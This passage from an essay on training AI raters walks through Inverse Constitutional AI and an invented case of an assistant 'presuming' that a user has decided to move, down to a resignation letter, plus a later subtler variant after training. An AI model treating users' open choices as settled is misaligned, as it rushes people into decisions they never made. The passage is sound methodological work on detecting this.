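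Developers can also work backward from choices to principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* describes a method that searches for written principles that best help a language model reproduce raters' choices. This is a good way to discover what raters were doing. If they were rewarding length, an accurate set of principles would include "prefer the longer answer", which is useful to know but doesn't define helpfulness. The method can also miss preferences. Movva and colleagues report that it didn't detect LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers.

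Written principles and AI judges therefore move the need for a concept from the raters to the people who write the text and the people or models that interpret it. One advantage is that a few people can think about a text for months. But a text won't make up for the whole team's failure to recognize a behavior.

### From open reading to trained comparison

An invented case shows how a developer might combine these methods. Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that they might move to Leeds one day. A few messages later the assistant compares schools there, and then it drafts a resignation letter that mentions "my upcoming move". Each reply is fluent and useful, but the user never decided to move.

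A rater who saw one of these replies by itself would probably approve of it. The developer knows only that some users have complained of feeling rushed. She gives three readers 200 whole conversations, half from users who complained and half chosen at random, so that the readers also see what normally happens. She asks them to write down whatever strikes them and, for now, to avoid ready-made terms like "sycophantic" or "manipulative". One reader writes "she never said she was going", and another writes "the plan got ahead of him".

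The readers then sort their notes. They set aside the conversations in which the assistant only misremembered a fact. In 23 others, the assistant treats something the user had left open as already decided. The readers call this "presuming" and write a definition, with examples of what doesn't count, such as a reply that says "if you do move".

Two of the readers separately label 60 new conversations. Each finds presuming in 20, but only 14 of those are the same conversations, so their labels differ on 12. They agree 80% of the time, compared with 56% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.55. In eight of the 12, the assistant says "assuming you move" once and then drops the qualification. The readers argue about these cases and decide that the assistant is presuming from the point where it drops the qualification. On 60 more conversations they disagree about only four, and kappa rises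 to 0.85. They then relabel the earlier conversations by the new rule.

So far the readers have shown only that they agree with each other. The developer needs a check that doesn't depend on them, like the one the trains provided for LIGO. She takes 100 conversations in which the assistant planned around a decision, half of which the readers have marked as presuming, and asks the users whether they had really made that decision. Users say no in 41 of the 50 marked conversations and in 6 of the 50 others.

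It doesn't show that presuming is bad. When she asks the users, most object to presuming if the decision was about a job or a house, but hardly anyone minds if it was about dinner. She therefore treats which reply presumes more as a separate question from how much that should count against it.

The developer next gives frame-of-reference training to a randomly chosen half of the raters. All the raters then read whole conversations, each with two possible next replies, and choose the reply that presumes more. A colleague made these pairs by editing replies, so the right answers are known. The developer suspects that raters will judge by how confident a reply sounds, so in a third of the pairs the reply that presumes more sounds hesitant and the other sounds confident.

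The untrained raters are right on 60% of all pairs but only 35% of the pairs where tone is misleading. The trained raters are right on 85% of all pairs and 78% of the misleading ones, so they haven't just learned to listen for confidence. She can start collecting their comparisons of real replies and use those comparisons to train a reward model.

She also gives the raters a button for anything the question doesn't cover. A few weeks after the next round of training, they start pressing it for replies like "Should I book the van for the 3rd or the 10th?" The assistant no longer states that the user is moving, but its question doesn't offer staying as an option. The readers have to decide whether this is presuming, and if it is, they will need to review the pairs they have already labeled.
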